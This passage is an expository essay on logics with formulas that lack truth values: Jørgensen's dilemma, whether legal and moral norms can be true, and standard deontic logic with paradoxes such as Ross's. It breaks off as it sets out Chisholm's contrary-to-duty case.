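# Logics with formulas that have no truth value, and reasoning about legal and other norms

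## What does it mean for a formula to have no truth value?

Logic is the study of what follows from what. Textbook logic, which descends from Gottlob Frege's work in the late nineteenth century, explains "follows from" in terms of truth. Every sentence is either true or false, and a conclusion follows from premises when it must be true if they are all true. Much ordinary reasoning does not obviously fit this account. People draw conclusions from orders, statutes, contracts and permissions, and it sounds odd to call an order true. Claims about what "might" or "must" be the case raise a similar doubt, because it is hard to say which fact about the world would make them true. Since the 1930s, philosophers, logicians and legal theorists have tried to work out what logic, if any, such sentences have. Much of this work belongs to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

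### Formulas, truth values and consequence

A formula is a string of symbols built from simple parts by fixed rules. The simplest formulas, called atoms, are letters such as p and q, which stand for whole sentences. If A and B are formulas, then so are ¬A ("not A"), A ∧ B ("A and B"), A ∨ B ("A or B") and A → B ("if A, then B"). So p → q is a formula, but p → on its own is not.

An interpretation assigns each atom one of two truth values, true or false. The value of a longer formula depends only on the values of its parts. ¬A is true exactly when A is false, and A → B is false exactly when A is true and B is false. For example, if an interpretation makes p true and q false, then p → q is false.

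Bivalence is the principle that every formula is either true or false, and not both. For example, "Kyiv is a city" is true and "Mount Everest is a city" is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) distinguishes this principle, which is about the logic, from the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, which is a formula in the logic.

Consequence is the relation between premises and what follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it does charge high fees; so only the rich will enrol. The conclusion follows whether or not any university really does this. The argument has the form p → q, p, therefore q, and of the four ways to assign truth values to p and q, the only one that makes both premises true also makes q true. If we swap the second premise with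 the conclusion, the argument becomes p → q, q, therefore p. When p is false and q is true, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. Logicians call such an interpretation a counterexample. Under Alfred Tarski's 1936 definition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, consequence preserves truth, because a conclusion is a consequence of some premises if and only if no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false.

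### Possible worlds

No truth table can define the box, □ ("necessarily"), or the diamond, ◇ ("possibly"), because the truth value of a sentence does not determine the truth value of "necessarily" plus that sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out that "Dogs are dogs" and "Dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true.

The usual remedy is to evaluate formulas at possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. *Basic Language*, a chapter of online notes on modal logic, defines a model as a triple (W, R, V). W is a set of worlds, R is an accessibility relation that determines which worlds count as possible from a given world, and V lists the worlds at which each atom is true. The formula □A is true at a world when A is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇A is true at a world when A is true at at least one accessible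 world.

A model with two worlds illustrates this. Let p be "the gate is shut", true at w₂ and false at w₁, and let both worlds be accessible from w₁. Then ◇p is true at w₁ because p is true at w₂, but □p is false at w₁ because w₁ is accessible from itself and p is false there. If w₂ is instead the only world accessible from w₁, □p is true at w₁ although p is still false there. This would be wrong if □ expressed necessity, since whatever is necessary is the case, but it is roughly right if □ expresses obligation. If the accessible worlds are those where everyone does as they ought, the model describes an open gate that ought to be shut.

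A modal logic of obligation is still bivalent. Every formula, with or without a box, is true or false at each world. An argument is valid when, in every model, the conclusion is true at every world where all the premises are true.

### Four ways to lack a known truth value

If nobody has counted the coins in a sealed jar, the sentence "The number of coins in the jar is even" still has a truth value, but nobody knows which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frege's view that logic deals with truth itself, not with what people take to be true. On this view, ignorance alone does not threaten bivalence.

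A truth-value gap, by contrast, occurs when a sentence is of a kind that can be true or false (philosophers call it truth-apt) but is neither in the case at hand. The standard example is a sentence with a name or description that refers to nothing, such as "The king of France is wise", since there is no king of France. P. F. Strawson held that when reference fails in this way, the question of truth or falsity does not arise. Bertrand Russell had held that such sentences are false. Intuition does not settle the dispute. According to a summary on the bibliography site PhilPapers, under the heading *presuppositional account of descriptions*, many people find Strawson's verdict plausible for "The King of France is bald" but much less so for "The King of France is sitting in that chair".

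Vague words are the other usual source of gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him again will not help, and neither will reflecting on the word "tall". That is what separates him from the jar of coins, where somebody could open the lid. (Some philosophers do think that "tall" has a sharp boundary which nobody can know. If they are right, he is a case of ignorance after all.)

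A formula with no truth value is neither true nor false. This is different from having a third value, although there are logics with truth tables for three or more values. An argument can still be valid when one of its premises has no truth value. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, van Fraassen (1966) considers this argument: Mortimer is a man; if Mortimer is a man, then Mortimer is mortal; so Mortimer is mortal. Suppose that "Mortimer" refers to nobody and the first premise has no truth value. The argument is still valid, because if its premises were true, its conclusion would be true as well. Mortimer's existence is one more factual condition for the truth of the premises, and validity doesn't require the premises to be true. Truth-value gaps do force a choice about what validity requires. With only two values, an argument that preserves truth also never leads from premises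 that are not false to a false conclusion. Once there are gaps, these are two separate requirements, as van Fraassen notes, crediting Paul Benacerraf.

"Close the door" has no truth value either, but the reason is that it is not truth-apt, meaning that it is not the kind of sentence that can be true or false. "The king of France is wise" falls in a gap because France has no king, and it would be true or false if there were one, whereas no change in the world would make "Close the door" true. One can only satisfy or violate an order. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, reports wide though not universal agreement that prescriptions cannot be true or false. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of the book *Norm and Action* (1963), treated the point as obvious, asking whether anyone would want to call the prohibition "No through traffic"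 true or false. He added that such expressions are meaningful, and blamed the contrary opinion, once current in some philosophical circles, on the dogma that a sentence has meaning only if observation could verify it.

Grammar is a poor guide to which expressions can be true or false. Von Wright gives the example of the Finnish constitution, where the indicative statement that the president "assumes office on 1 March" sets a rule rather than describing what happens. A pedestrian light reading "Cross now" is in the imperative, but it only permits people to cross.

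Finally, some sentences seem impossible to assess without a body of information. Ann has not looked for the keys and says, "They might be in the car." Ben has just seen them in a drawer and cannot accept this. The location of the keys is the same for both, and Ann and Ben may differ only in what they know. An information state is the set of worlds that someone's information leaves open. Ann's state contains a world where the keys are in the car, and Ben's does not. On one view, "might" sentences are ordinary statements about what somebody knows, and so are true or false. On a more radical view, they can be assessed only by whether a given information state supports them. On either view, the case differs from the jar of coins, because Ann's sentence is appropriate precisely when the matter is open for her.

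### Norms and statements about norms

An obvious objection to the claim that norms are not truth-apt is that people argue about what the law is, look it up and get it wrong, so there must be something to be right or wrong about. There is, and the reply to the objection depends on an ambiguity.

Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, uses the sentence "Parking here is forbidden". A parking attendant with the authority to forbid parking can do so by uttering it, which issues a norm that drivers can then obey or violate. A passer-by can use the same words to tell a driver about an existing prohibition. This is a statement about a norm, and it is false if the council lifted the ban last week, even if the passer-by is sincere. A statement that a certain norm exists or is in force is usually called a norm-proposition.

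Von Wright distinguished stating that a norm exists from issuing the norm by asking "Why?". If I ask why I may park in front of your house, the answer can be that a regulation permits it, because the existence of the regulation makes the statement that I may park there true. But if I ask why there is such a permission, the answer has to mention the aims of whoever granted it, and it is not enough to say that the regulation exists. The same utterance can both state a norm and issue it, as when a sergeant reminds a soldier of an order and by the same words gives it again. Von Wright did not think this was a reason to doubt that the two uses are logically distinct.

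Von Wright credited the distinction to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, whose *Om rätt och moral* ("On Law and Morals", 1941) separated "genuine" legal sentences, which lay down the law, from "spurious" ones, which report it. Frändberg's *Ingemar Hedenius och rätten* (2009) explains it with the Swedish rule that cars must keep to the right. In the statute book, the sentence has no truth value. When someone says it to an English tourist who asks about Swedish traffic law, it is true or false depending on the date. It is true on 1 July 2008 and false on 1 July 1958, when Swedes still drove on the left. The report includes an unspoken clause, "according to the law in force in Sweden at that time", which the statute does not.

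Hedenius needed the distinction to defend legal scholarship's status as a science. The philosopher Axel Hägerström had taught that sentences expressing norms are neither true nor false. Legal scholarship seemed to consist of such sentences, which would mean it was not a science, because a science needs sentences that can be true. According to Frändberg, Hedenius answered that Hägerström was right about the sentences in statutes but wrong about those in law books, which describe what the law is.

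In *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, Risto Hilpinen argues instead that the attendant and the passer-by put forward the same proposition. The attendant's utterance makes it true, while the passer-by's assertion is true only if existing norms make it so. If Hilpinen is right, ordinary truth-based logic applies to norms through the propositions that are their content. This makes the view attractive, but its defenders have to explain what an order such as "Open the door" has in common with a proposition made true by being uttered.

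### What validity and the connectives could mean

If norms cannot be true or false, what makes an argument with norms as premises valid? Vranas imagines a restaurant sign telling people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. You tell a well-dressed stranger not to enter without a reservation, and when she asks why, you say that this follows from the sign, as it seems to. But under Tarski's wording of the truth-preserving definition, anything would follow from an order such as "Close the door", which is absurd. No interpretation makes an order true, so none makes the order true and the conclusion false. The premises in the Mortimer example, by contrast, could have been true.

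*Imperatives and Logical Consequence* (Clark-Younger, 2014) presents three plausible claims that cannot all be true: imperatives can stand in the relation of logical consequence, imperatives are not truth-apt, and only truth-apt things can stand in that relation. Every theory of the subject has to reject one of them. This is known as Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who posed it in 1937.

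Textbook logic defines "and", "not" and "if" by truth values, so it is unclear what they mean when applied to formulas that have none. Satisfaction is not an easy substitute for truth in the definition of "if". You satisfy the order "If it rains, run" by running in the rain and violate it by standing still in the rain. On a dry day, according to Vranas, you do neither, whereas the textbook's p → q is true whenever p is false. Some philosophers, however, would count the order as satisfied on a dry day.

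A conditional order is not satisfied when its condition fails, which causes a problem for "and". Combining "If you sing, dance" and "If you don't sing, dance" should give "Dance". But if satisfying a conjunction means satisfying both parts, nobody could satisfy this one, because one of the two conditions always fails. In textbook logic, negating the statement "If you sing, you dance" means saying that you sing and do not dance. But the natural opposite of the order "If you sing, dance" is "If you sing, don't dance", which does not tell you to sing.

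In sentences about norms, even a plain "not" is ambiguous. A passer-by who says "Parking here is not forbidden" is reporting that no prohibition exists, but a parking attendant who says the same thing may be granting a permission that did not exist before.

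## Why do norms seem to have no logic?

### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1913 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that science cannot provide a foundation for morality, because scientific sentences are in the indicative mood, moral ones are in the imperative, and only indicatives follow from indicatives. As Jörg Hansen explains in a chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Poincaré still saw a place for logic in morality. He thought that moral feeling could supply an imperative as one premise and science an indicative as the other, and that a new imperative would follow from the two.

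Jørgensen (1937), in *Imperatives and logic*, accepted the argument but thought that it ruled out Poincaré's mixed inferences too. The logic books of the time defined an inference as a step from some judgments to another judgment whose truth depends on the truth of the first ones. By that definition an imperative can be neither a premise nor a conclusion. People can obey "Be quiet" or ignore it, and think it justified or not, but Jørgensen saw no sense in asking whether it is true, and no way to find out.

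Yet some inferences with imperatives look perfectly good. With Jørgensen's own example, the three claims of the dilemma are:

1. Only sentences that can be true or false can be premises or conclusions of an inference.
2. Imperatives, and norms in general, are neither true nor false.
3. "Keep your promises; this is a promise of yours; so keep this promise" is a valid inference.

Jørgensen found such conclusions "just as inescapable" as those of any ordinary syllogism. He pointed out that if the first premise were "Don't keep your promises", then "Don't keep this promise" would follow just as clearly, so the inference does not depend on people approving of keeping promises.

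Walter Dubislav had discussed such inferences in a 1937 article that Jørgensen cites. His example goes from "Thou shalt not kill" to "Cain shall not kill Abel", and he thought the real inference is between descriptive sentences that correspond to the two orders. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave the dilemma its name in 1941. He also objected that such logics would let people infer "Post the letter or burn it" from "Post the letter", which is now known as Ross's paradox. Von Wright changed his mind about the second claim. His 1951 paper, which founded modern deontic logic, treated norms as propositions that may be true or false. He called this a mistake in 1957, as Sievers (2016) recalls in *Playing with Philosophical Puzzles*, but still held that norms are subject to logical law.

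The usual argument for the second claim goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. If I describe an open door as closed, my description is wrong, but if I order you to close the door and you leave it open, the fault is in what you did, not in my order. Hage makes a similar point about law in *Norms as functions and as individuals*. The rule that car drivers must carry a licence creates that duty rather than informing drivers of one they already had.

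Hansen rejects the third claim. He argues in his chapter that ordinary language contains no inferences from one imperative to another, although people do argue about what existing orders require of them. Most writers have not rejected the claim, because they found the promise example too convincing.

### "Not", "or" and "if"

David Makinson complained in 1999 that his colleagues were ignoring the dilemma and routinely applying "and", "or" and "most spectacularly 'not'" to norms. *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Hansen, 2008) quotes his complaint. The truth table for "not" has no row for a formula without a truth value.

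In *Deontic Logic*, another chapter of *Norm and Action*, von Wright considers what "not" could mean for norms. The negation of the order "Open the window" could be an order not to open it, a permission to leave it shut, or the statement that nobody has ordered anyone to open it. To choose between these, von Wright borrows some conditions from the negation of propositions. The negation of a norm should itself be a norm, which excludes the statement. Each norm should have only one negation, and if one norm is the negation of another, the second should also be the negation of the first. The only norm that could plausibly be the negation of the permission "You may open the window" is the prohibition "Don't open the window". So the negation of the prohibition has to be the permission, and cannot be the order "Open the window". By the same reasoning, the negation of "Open the window" is "You may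 leave it shut".

However, von Wright's list also includes the condition that either a proposition or its negation must be true, and it is hard to see how norms could satisfy anything similar. If nobody has given instructions about the window, there is neither an order to open it nor a permission to leave it shut.

"Or" is just as difficult. "Stop smoking or leave the room", another of von Wright's examples, is a single order that lets the smoker choose. It does not combine two orders, because the speaker has ordered neither "Stop smoking" nor "Leave the room". A smoker who misheard the order might say, "Either we have to stop smoking or we have to leave." This does join two sentences about what the smokers must do, but it is a statement about which order the speaker gave, and it doesn't give the smokers a choice.

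An order can come after "then" but not after "if". "If leave the room, take your coat" is ungrammatical. A speaker can say "If you must leave the room, take your coat" without ordering anybody to leave, even if an usher who says "You must leave the room" on its own is giving an order. Yet people combine the two in arguments such as "If you must leave the room, take your coat; you must leave the room; so take your coat". The argument works only if "you must leave the room" means the same thing both times. Moral philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem.

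Early attempts to combine norms with ordinary conditionals went badly. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a logic of "ought" in 1926, and Kurt Grelling later proposed a rule for such a logic. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara tell the story in their chapter of the handbook. Writing Oq for "it ought to be that q", the rule is that if r follows from p and q together, then p and Oq together imply Or. In 1939 Karl Reach put ¬p in place of q, and p in place of r. Since p follows trivially from p and ¬p, the rule gives

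(p ∧ O¬p) → Op.

So if I have parked where I ought not to park, I ought to have parked there. Hilpinen and McNamara blame such results mainly on confusing "if p, then it ought to be that q" with "it ought to be that if p, then q", which is a different problem from the lack of truth values. But they think these failures may have encouraged the late-1930s scepticism about a logic of norms.

Hage explains that textbook logic can't just drop the requirement that every premise has a truth value, because its definition of validity relies on truth values twice. A valid argument has to preserve truth in every logically possible world, and a world is logically possible only if the truth values in it fit the truth tables. Goranko (2020) describes a more general difficulty. Reasoning with norms mixes facts, norms, actions and judgments about whether people have complied, and it may be too much to expect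 one sort of formula to express them all.

Von Wright's solution was to use the connectives only when he read his formulas as statements about norms. He admitted he did not know whether this made his system a logic of norms or a logic of statements about them. Things would be much simpler if Jørgensen's second claim were false and norms did have truth values. The promise inference could then be valid in the textbook sense, and "not", "or" and "if" could keep their truth tables.

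### Are norms true of a moral or legal reality?

The legal philosopher Georges Kalinowski thought that legal and moral norms are true or false, and he appealed to the way people talk. People say it is true that slander is forbidden, or that one must respect another person's right to life. They would still say so if a legislature had never enacted such a norm, or had proclaimed the opposite. A report of what the law is becomes false when the law changes, so these people cannot simply be reporting the law. They seem to regard the norm itself as true.

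Hansen replies that Kalinowski confuses a norm's truth with its validity, by which he means a society's recognition of it. I find this convincing for a rule like driving on the right, which nobody would call true in a country that had not adopted it.

It is weaker for slander. Someone who condemns slander in a society with no norm against it is not making a mistake about what that society recognises. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts which do not depend on what anyone thinks, and if they are right, this person may be stating one. But then the promise inference would be valid in the textbook sense only if moral realism, or something like it, were true. That would be strange, since the inference looks just as good to people who reject moral realism.

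Kalinowski's view also doesn't cover Jørgensen's original examples. Bahanov (2020), in *Truth in Legal Norms*, credits Kalinowski with the view that any grammatical sentence can be assessed for truth, but Hansen cites two passages in which Kalinowski says that imperatives in the strict sense are neither true nor false. If so, his view doesn't solve the problem for imperatives such as "Be quiet".

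Law offers a less ambitious kind of reality to appeal to. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor holds that a legal sentence has an unspoken prefix, "according to the law", much as a sentence about a novel has the prefix "in the story". Bahanov compares this to a children's song in which the sea and the sky are orange. "The sky is orange" is true in the song, and likewise "Whoever commits theft shall go to prison for up to eight years" is true in Bulgarian law. To conclude that a certain person should go to prison, a court must also add the prefix to the premise that this person committed theft. This is a fair description of what courts do. But a sentence that begins "according to Bulgarian law" is a norm-proposition, or what Hedenius called a report of the law, with the unspoken clause written out. Its truth does not show that what parliament enacted is true.

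Bahanov goes further and suggests that a legal norm, such as the rule against theft, is also true in the real world when a court applies it, and untrue when the thief goes free. This can't be right, because the rule is still in force when a thief escapes punishment. Marmor himself, in a passage Bahanov quotes, denies that the truth value of an imperative can depend on compliance.

### Truth without a world of norms

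Volpe (1999), in *A Minimalist Solution to Jørgensen's Dilemma*, argues that norms can be true without any special reality for them to match. He relies on Paul Horwich's minimalist theory, in which the instances of one schema define the notion of truth:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

On this theory, "true" does not refer to any deep property of propositions. The word is useful because it lets people accept or reject propositions without stating them, or even knowing exactly what they are, as in "Everything she told you is true." If p is "you ought to keep this promise", anyone who thinks that you ought to keep the promise has to agree that p is true, and does not need to believe in a "world of norms" to do so. Volpe concludes that reasoning about norms transmits truth in the same sense as reasoning about anything else.

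This weakens one of Jørgensen's reasons for the second claim, namely that nobody could test whether an order is true. For a minimalist, whatever justifies believing that you ought to keep the promise also justifies calling that belief true. But the schema works only when p is already a proposition. It fails for the imperative "keep this promise", because "The proposition that keep this promise is true if and only if keep this promise" is not a sentence.

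So Volpe's solution covers sentences with "ought", but even for these it leaves open whether someone who issues a norm is putting forward a proposition. When a parking attendant forbids parking by saying "Parking here is forbidden", the sentence fits the schema, but the attendant may only be using a sentence that could express a proposition, without putting one forward. Which of these the attendant is doing depends on what it is to issue a norm, which a theory of truth does not settle.

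### Orders that make themselves true

Hilpinen thinks that the attendant does put forward a proposition and makes it true by doing so, and he means the same account to cover orders. Jørgensen had divided an order such as "Risto, close the door" into an imperative factor and a description of what is ordered, that Risto closes the door. In *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, Hilpinen argues that the content of the order is instead that Risto is required to close the door, and that giving the order makes this true if the speaker has the necessary authority. Saying "You are hereby required to close the door" makes the speaker's purpose clearer but does not change the content.

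Hilpinen's main argument is that a later report, "Risto is required to close the door", represents the order correctly only if it has the same content as the order. An observation by Hans Kamp about permissions supports him. If you tell me, "You may take an apple", I don't need to know whether you are giving me permission or telling me about a permission I already have. I may take an apple if you have the authority to permit it or are right that I already have permission.

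If this is correct, Jørgensen's inference is unproblematic, because each step is true or false. You are required to keep your promises, this is a promise of yours, and so you are required to keep it. The problem with "if" also disappears, because "you are required to leave the room" has the same content whether an usher uses it to give an order or somebody else puts it after "if".

Other writers have gone further. Peña (2006), in *Imperativos, preceptos y normas*, treats imperatives as assertions that are true because someone utters them. *Solucionando o dilema de Jørgensen*, a Portuguese essay, considers the idea that a norm is a proposition and exists when that proposition is true. Repealing a norm would then mean making a true proposition false. But people can violate norms, and it is hard to see how anyone could violate a proposition. Hilpinen and McNamara distinguish norms from propositions.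 They say that norms begin to exist when someone enacts them and cease to exist when someone repeals them, and they accept that norms, unlike their contents, are neither true nor false. The discussion continues in *Deontic logic and the propositional nature of norms* (2024), which takes up the question in connection with Jørgensen's dilemma.

One can resist Hilpinen's argument about reports. Guastini's *Two conceptions of norms* describes a distinction drawn by the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. On the "hyletic" conception, a norm is the meaning of a prescriptive sentence, as a proposition is the meaning of a descriptive one. On the "expressive" conception, the act of commanding makes something a norm, and the content of the command is an ordinary proposition. Hilpinen's view is hyletic, except that he thinks the meanings of prescriptive sentences have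 truth values, which Alchourrón and Bulygin denied. A supporter of the expressive conception can say that the report about Risto is true because somebody commanded him to close the door. The report then describes the command and does not need to share its content.

Guastini (2018), in *Normative Propositions Reconsidered*, objects that someone who echoes a norm is repeating or applying it, not describing it. This seems too strong. If a passer-by tells a driver that parking is forbidden, the driver can answer, "That's not true, they lifted the ban last week." That answer would be odd if the passer-by were merely repeating the norm.

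Orders from people who have no authority are also a problem for Hilpinen's account. Suppose a stranger tells Risto to close the door. Risto is not required to close it, so on Hilpinen's account the content of the order is false. But Risto would probably reply, "Who are you to tell me?" and not "That's false." Hilpinen could say that Risto is questioning the authority that would make the content true. Even so, the stranger's lack of authority explains what is wrong with the order, and calling its content false adds little.

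Legislatures, which do have authority, can enact rules that conflict. If enacting a rule makes its content true, a legislature could make it true both that an act is obligatory and that not doing it is obligatory. Alchourrón and Bulygin concluded from such cases that statements about existing norms have a different logic from norms themselves. Hilpinen, who thinks the two share one logic, has to allow both contents to be true or explain why one enactment failed.

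The hardest question for Hilpinen is about conclusions that nobody has issued. Suppose an authority orders you to keep your promises but never mentions a particular promise you have made. No utterance has made it true that you are required to keep that one. Hilpinen can reply that if we regard a system of norms as closed under deduction, it also contains the logical consequences of what the authority lays down. But Jørgensen was more or less asking whether norms have consequences that nobody has laid down. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that in law they do not. As Sievers explains his view, a general rule and the facts of a case do not by themselves produce a norm for that case, because a judge still has to enact it. Against this, it seems right that a thief is liable to prison before any judge has spoken, and that a judge who ignored this would be getting the law wrong. But the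 thief's liability is a fact about what the law requires, and one can state it without supposing that the law itself is true.

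## How does modal logic treat obligation?

Most deontic logicians worked without a solution to Jørgensen's dilemma. They assumed that a sentence such as "It is obligatory that you keep this promise" is true or false, whether or not the norm behind it has a truth value, and asked what follows from such sentences. They usually start from a modal logic with "it is obligatory that" in place of "necessarily".

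### From a logic of acts to a logic of sentences

Fourteenth-century philosophers knew that "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" are related much as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" are. Von Wright built a formal system on this analogy in the 1951 paper *Deontic Logic*. In this system, the letters A and B stand for kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than for sentences or individual acts. You perform the act ¬A by not performing A, and the act A ∨ B by performing at least one of the two. Von Wright took permission as the basic notion and wrote PA for "A is permitted". A is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory, written OA, if ¬A is forbidden.

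Von Wright's system has two main principles. The first is that P(A ∨ B), meaning "A or B is permitted", holds exactly when PA or PB holds. For example, "speaking loudly or smoking" is permitted in a reading room if and only if at least one of them is. The same is not true of "and", since you may be free to promise someone a gift, and free not to give it, but forbidden to promise it and then not give it. The second principle is that for any act, either the act or its negation is permitted. Otherwise the same act would be both obligatory and forbidden, which von Wright thought ordinary language rules out.

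In this system OOA is not a formula, because OA does not name an act. Von Wright also declined to count a tautologous act, such as smoking or not smoking, as obligatory, though he could find no logical argument either way. Hilpinen and McNamara's handbook chapter, *Deontic Logic*, describes two changes that turned the system into what is now called standard deontic logic, or SDL. First, logicians let the letters stand for sentences, so that O can go in front of any formula, including one that already contains O. Second, they made every logical truth obligatory. The second change excludes only codes that permit every act and require none, because in von Wright's system a contradictory act is permitted only if every act is.

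The language of SDL is that of textbook logic with one addition: if p is a formula, so is Op, "it is obligatory that p". Pp is short for ¬O¬p, and "it is forbidden that p" is O¬p. SDL contains all tautologies and two axioms:

K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → ¬O¬p

Suppose you ought to visit your neighbours, and it ought to be that if you visit them, you warn them first. Then, by K, you ought to warn them. D rules out contradictory obligations. The two rules of inference are modus ponens, which derives q from p and p → q, and necessitation, which derives Op when p is a theorem. Necessitation doesn't apply to statements that merely happen to be true.

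The semantics again uses possible worlds. The accessibility relation links each world to its ideal alternatives, which are the worlds where everything obligatory at the first world is the case. Op is true at a world when p is true at every ideal alternative, and Pp is true when p is true at one or more. D is valid because every world must have at least one ideal alternative, so p and ¬p cannot both be true at all of them.

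Logics of necessity usually have a further axiom, T, which is □p → p. With O for the box, it would mean that whatever ought to be the case is the case, but people violate their obligations, and the open gate that ought to be shut is a counterexample. Von Wright made this point in 1951 when he observed that performing an act implies nothing about whether it is permitted or forbidden. As McNamara recounts in an earlier essay, also called *Deontic Logic*, Mally's logic of "ought" failed because "it ought to be that p" and "p" were provably equivalent in it. Many logicians accept a weaker relative of T, O(Op → p), roughly "obligations ought to be met". It is not a theorem of SDL, but it becomes valid if every ideal alternative is also an ideal alternative to itself.

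Without T, Op does not imply that p is true in the actual world, but every formula containing O still has a truth value there. Op is true if p holds at all the ideal alternatives and false otherwise. So ¬Op, Op ∨ Oq and p → Oq get their values from the ordinary truth tables, and the difficulties with "not", "or" and "if" disappear.

They disappear because the model stipulates which worlds are ideal, without including any norm or authority. One can read Op as a norm-proposition, made true by the norms in force, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Deontic Logic* points out, one must then explain how a set of norms comes to require p. Leibniz had an idea that helps with this. He called obligatory whatever it is necessary for a good person to do. In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently turned this into a definition. In Kanger's version, d stands for "all normative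 demands are met", and Op means □(d → p), so meeting all the demands necessarily involves p. In Anderson's, Op means that if p is not the case, a sanction or a violation necessarily follows. If it is possible to meet all the demands, every theorem of SDL is provable from these definitions.

### "Post it or burn it"

Let p be "you post the letter" and q "you burn the letter". Ross's paradox takes four lines in SDL:

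1. p → (p ∨ q), a tautology
2. O(p → (p ∨ q)), from 1 by necessitation
3. O(p → (p ∨ q)) → (Op → O(p ∨ q)), an instance of K
4. Op → O(p ∨ q), from 2 and 3 by modus ponens

So if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. The same steps turn any theorem of the form p → q into Op → Oq. Logicians call this inheritance, because whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

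Doubts about such principles are much older than Ross. The fourteenth-century philosopher Roger Roseth pointed out that I am permitted to repent of my sin but not to be in sin, although nobody can repent of a sin without being in one. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) has the same structure. Jones ought to help Smith, whom somebody has robbed. If this means that it ought to be the case that somebody has robbed Smith and Jones helps him, then by inheritance it ought to be the case that somebody has robbed Smith. Prior had also objected to von Wright's use of O(A → B) to express "doing A commits you to doing B". Since O¬p → O(p → q) is a theorem, this would mean that if stealing is forbidden, stealing commits you to adultery.

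In *Deontic Logics*, von Wright (1967) reports the usual reply to Ross, which is that anyone who posts the letter thereby posts it or burns it, and that no law of logic lets us infer from this that burning it is permitted. On this view, Op → O(p ∨ q) is no stranger than p → (p ∨ q). Von Wright had tried to accept this reply but was never fully satisfied with it, though he later called the formula "not in the least paradoxical".

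Hansen records the change of mind in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* and thinks the disagreement comes from not settling what O means. Suppose Op means that p is necessary for meeting all the demands. If you cannot meet them without posting the letter, then you cannot meet them without posting or burning it, since doing neither would also leave it unposted. This conclusion is true but useless, and it would be alarming only if O(p ∨ q) meant that either act was sufficient. Ota Weinberger's window example shows the difference. Suppose you ought to leave the window closed and play the piano. It follows that you ought to play the piano. This sounds wrong if playing with the window open is forbidden, but playing is still necessary for doing what you ought to do.

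This seems a better response than weakening inheritance. Sven Danielsson proposed in 2005 that O(p ∧ q) should yield Op only when p and q are independent, in the sense that q can be true or false without p being true. This blocks the usual proof of Ross's formula, which splits p into (p ∨ q) ∧ p. Hansen gets around the restriction by adding an ordinary duty r, such as writing the letter. From Op and Or we get O(p ∧ r). Since p is equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q), this is the same as O((p ∨ q) ∧ ((p ∨ ¬q) ∧ r)). The two conjuncts pass Danielsson's test, so we can again derive O(p ∨ q).

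Part of the oddity may come from "or" rather than from obligation as such. "Post it or burn it" sounds like an offer of a choice, as permissions with "or" nearly always do. If I tell you that you may work or relax, you will infer that you may work and that you may relax. In SDL, however, P(p ∨ q) is equivalent only to Pp ∨ Pq. If at every ideal alternative you work and do not relax, "you may work or relax" is true and "you may relax" is false.

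It is tempting to add the missing principle, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq). The result is a disaster:

1. Op → Pp, which is D
2. Pp → P(p ∨ q), a theorem, by inheritance for permissions
3. P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), the new principle
4. Op → Pq, from 1, 2 and 3

Suppose SDL is extended with the principle that permission to do p or q entails permission to do each. Then Op → Pq follows, so if you ought to post the letter, you may burn it or do anything else. Substituting ¬p for q gives Op → P¬p, which is equivalent to Op → ¬Op, so nothing is obligatory. But necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, so the extended system is inconsistent. In 1951 von Wright said that a permission with "or" normally goes together with both permissions but does not entail them. By 1967 he no longer thought this defence entirely successful.

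### Two promises

You have promised Jones that you will meet him now, and you have promised Smith that you will not. If p is "you meet Jones", then Op and O¬p both seem true, and D makes them contradictory. One might simply drop D, but that does not help much:

1. Op, because of the promise to Jones
2. O¬p, because of the promise to Smith
3. p → (¬p → q), a tautology
4. Op → O(¬p → q), from 3 by inheritance
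5. O(¬p → q), from 1 and 4
6. O¬p → Oq, from 5 by K
7. Oq, from 2 and 6

Since q can be anything, two conflicting promises would make every act obligatory, including burning down the town hall. In terms of worlds, no world satisfies both promises, so you have no ideal alternatives, and every formula is trivially true at all of them. Conflict-tolerant logics give up one of the principles behind these steps. Other logicians keep SDL and say that it describes only what you ought to do all things considered, after stronger obligations override weaker ones, as when you miss a lunch appointment to help a choking child. This helps less when two promises are equally serious.

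Von Wright's 1951 system contained the law that nobody can be obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives. In a footnote, for which he thanked Peter Geach, he said the idea appears in Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person can get into such a position only through an earlier wrong act. The hardest problem for SDL turned out to be what people ought to do after they have done wrong.

### Jones stays at home

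In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a case in four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

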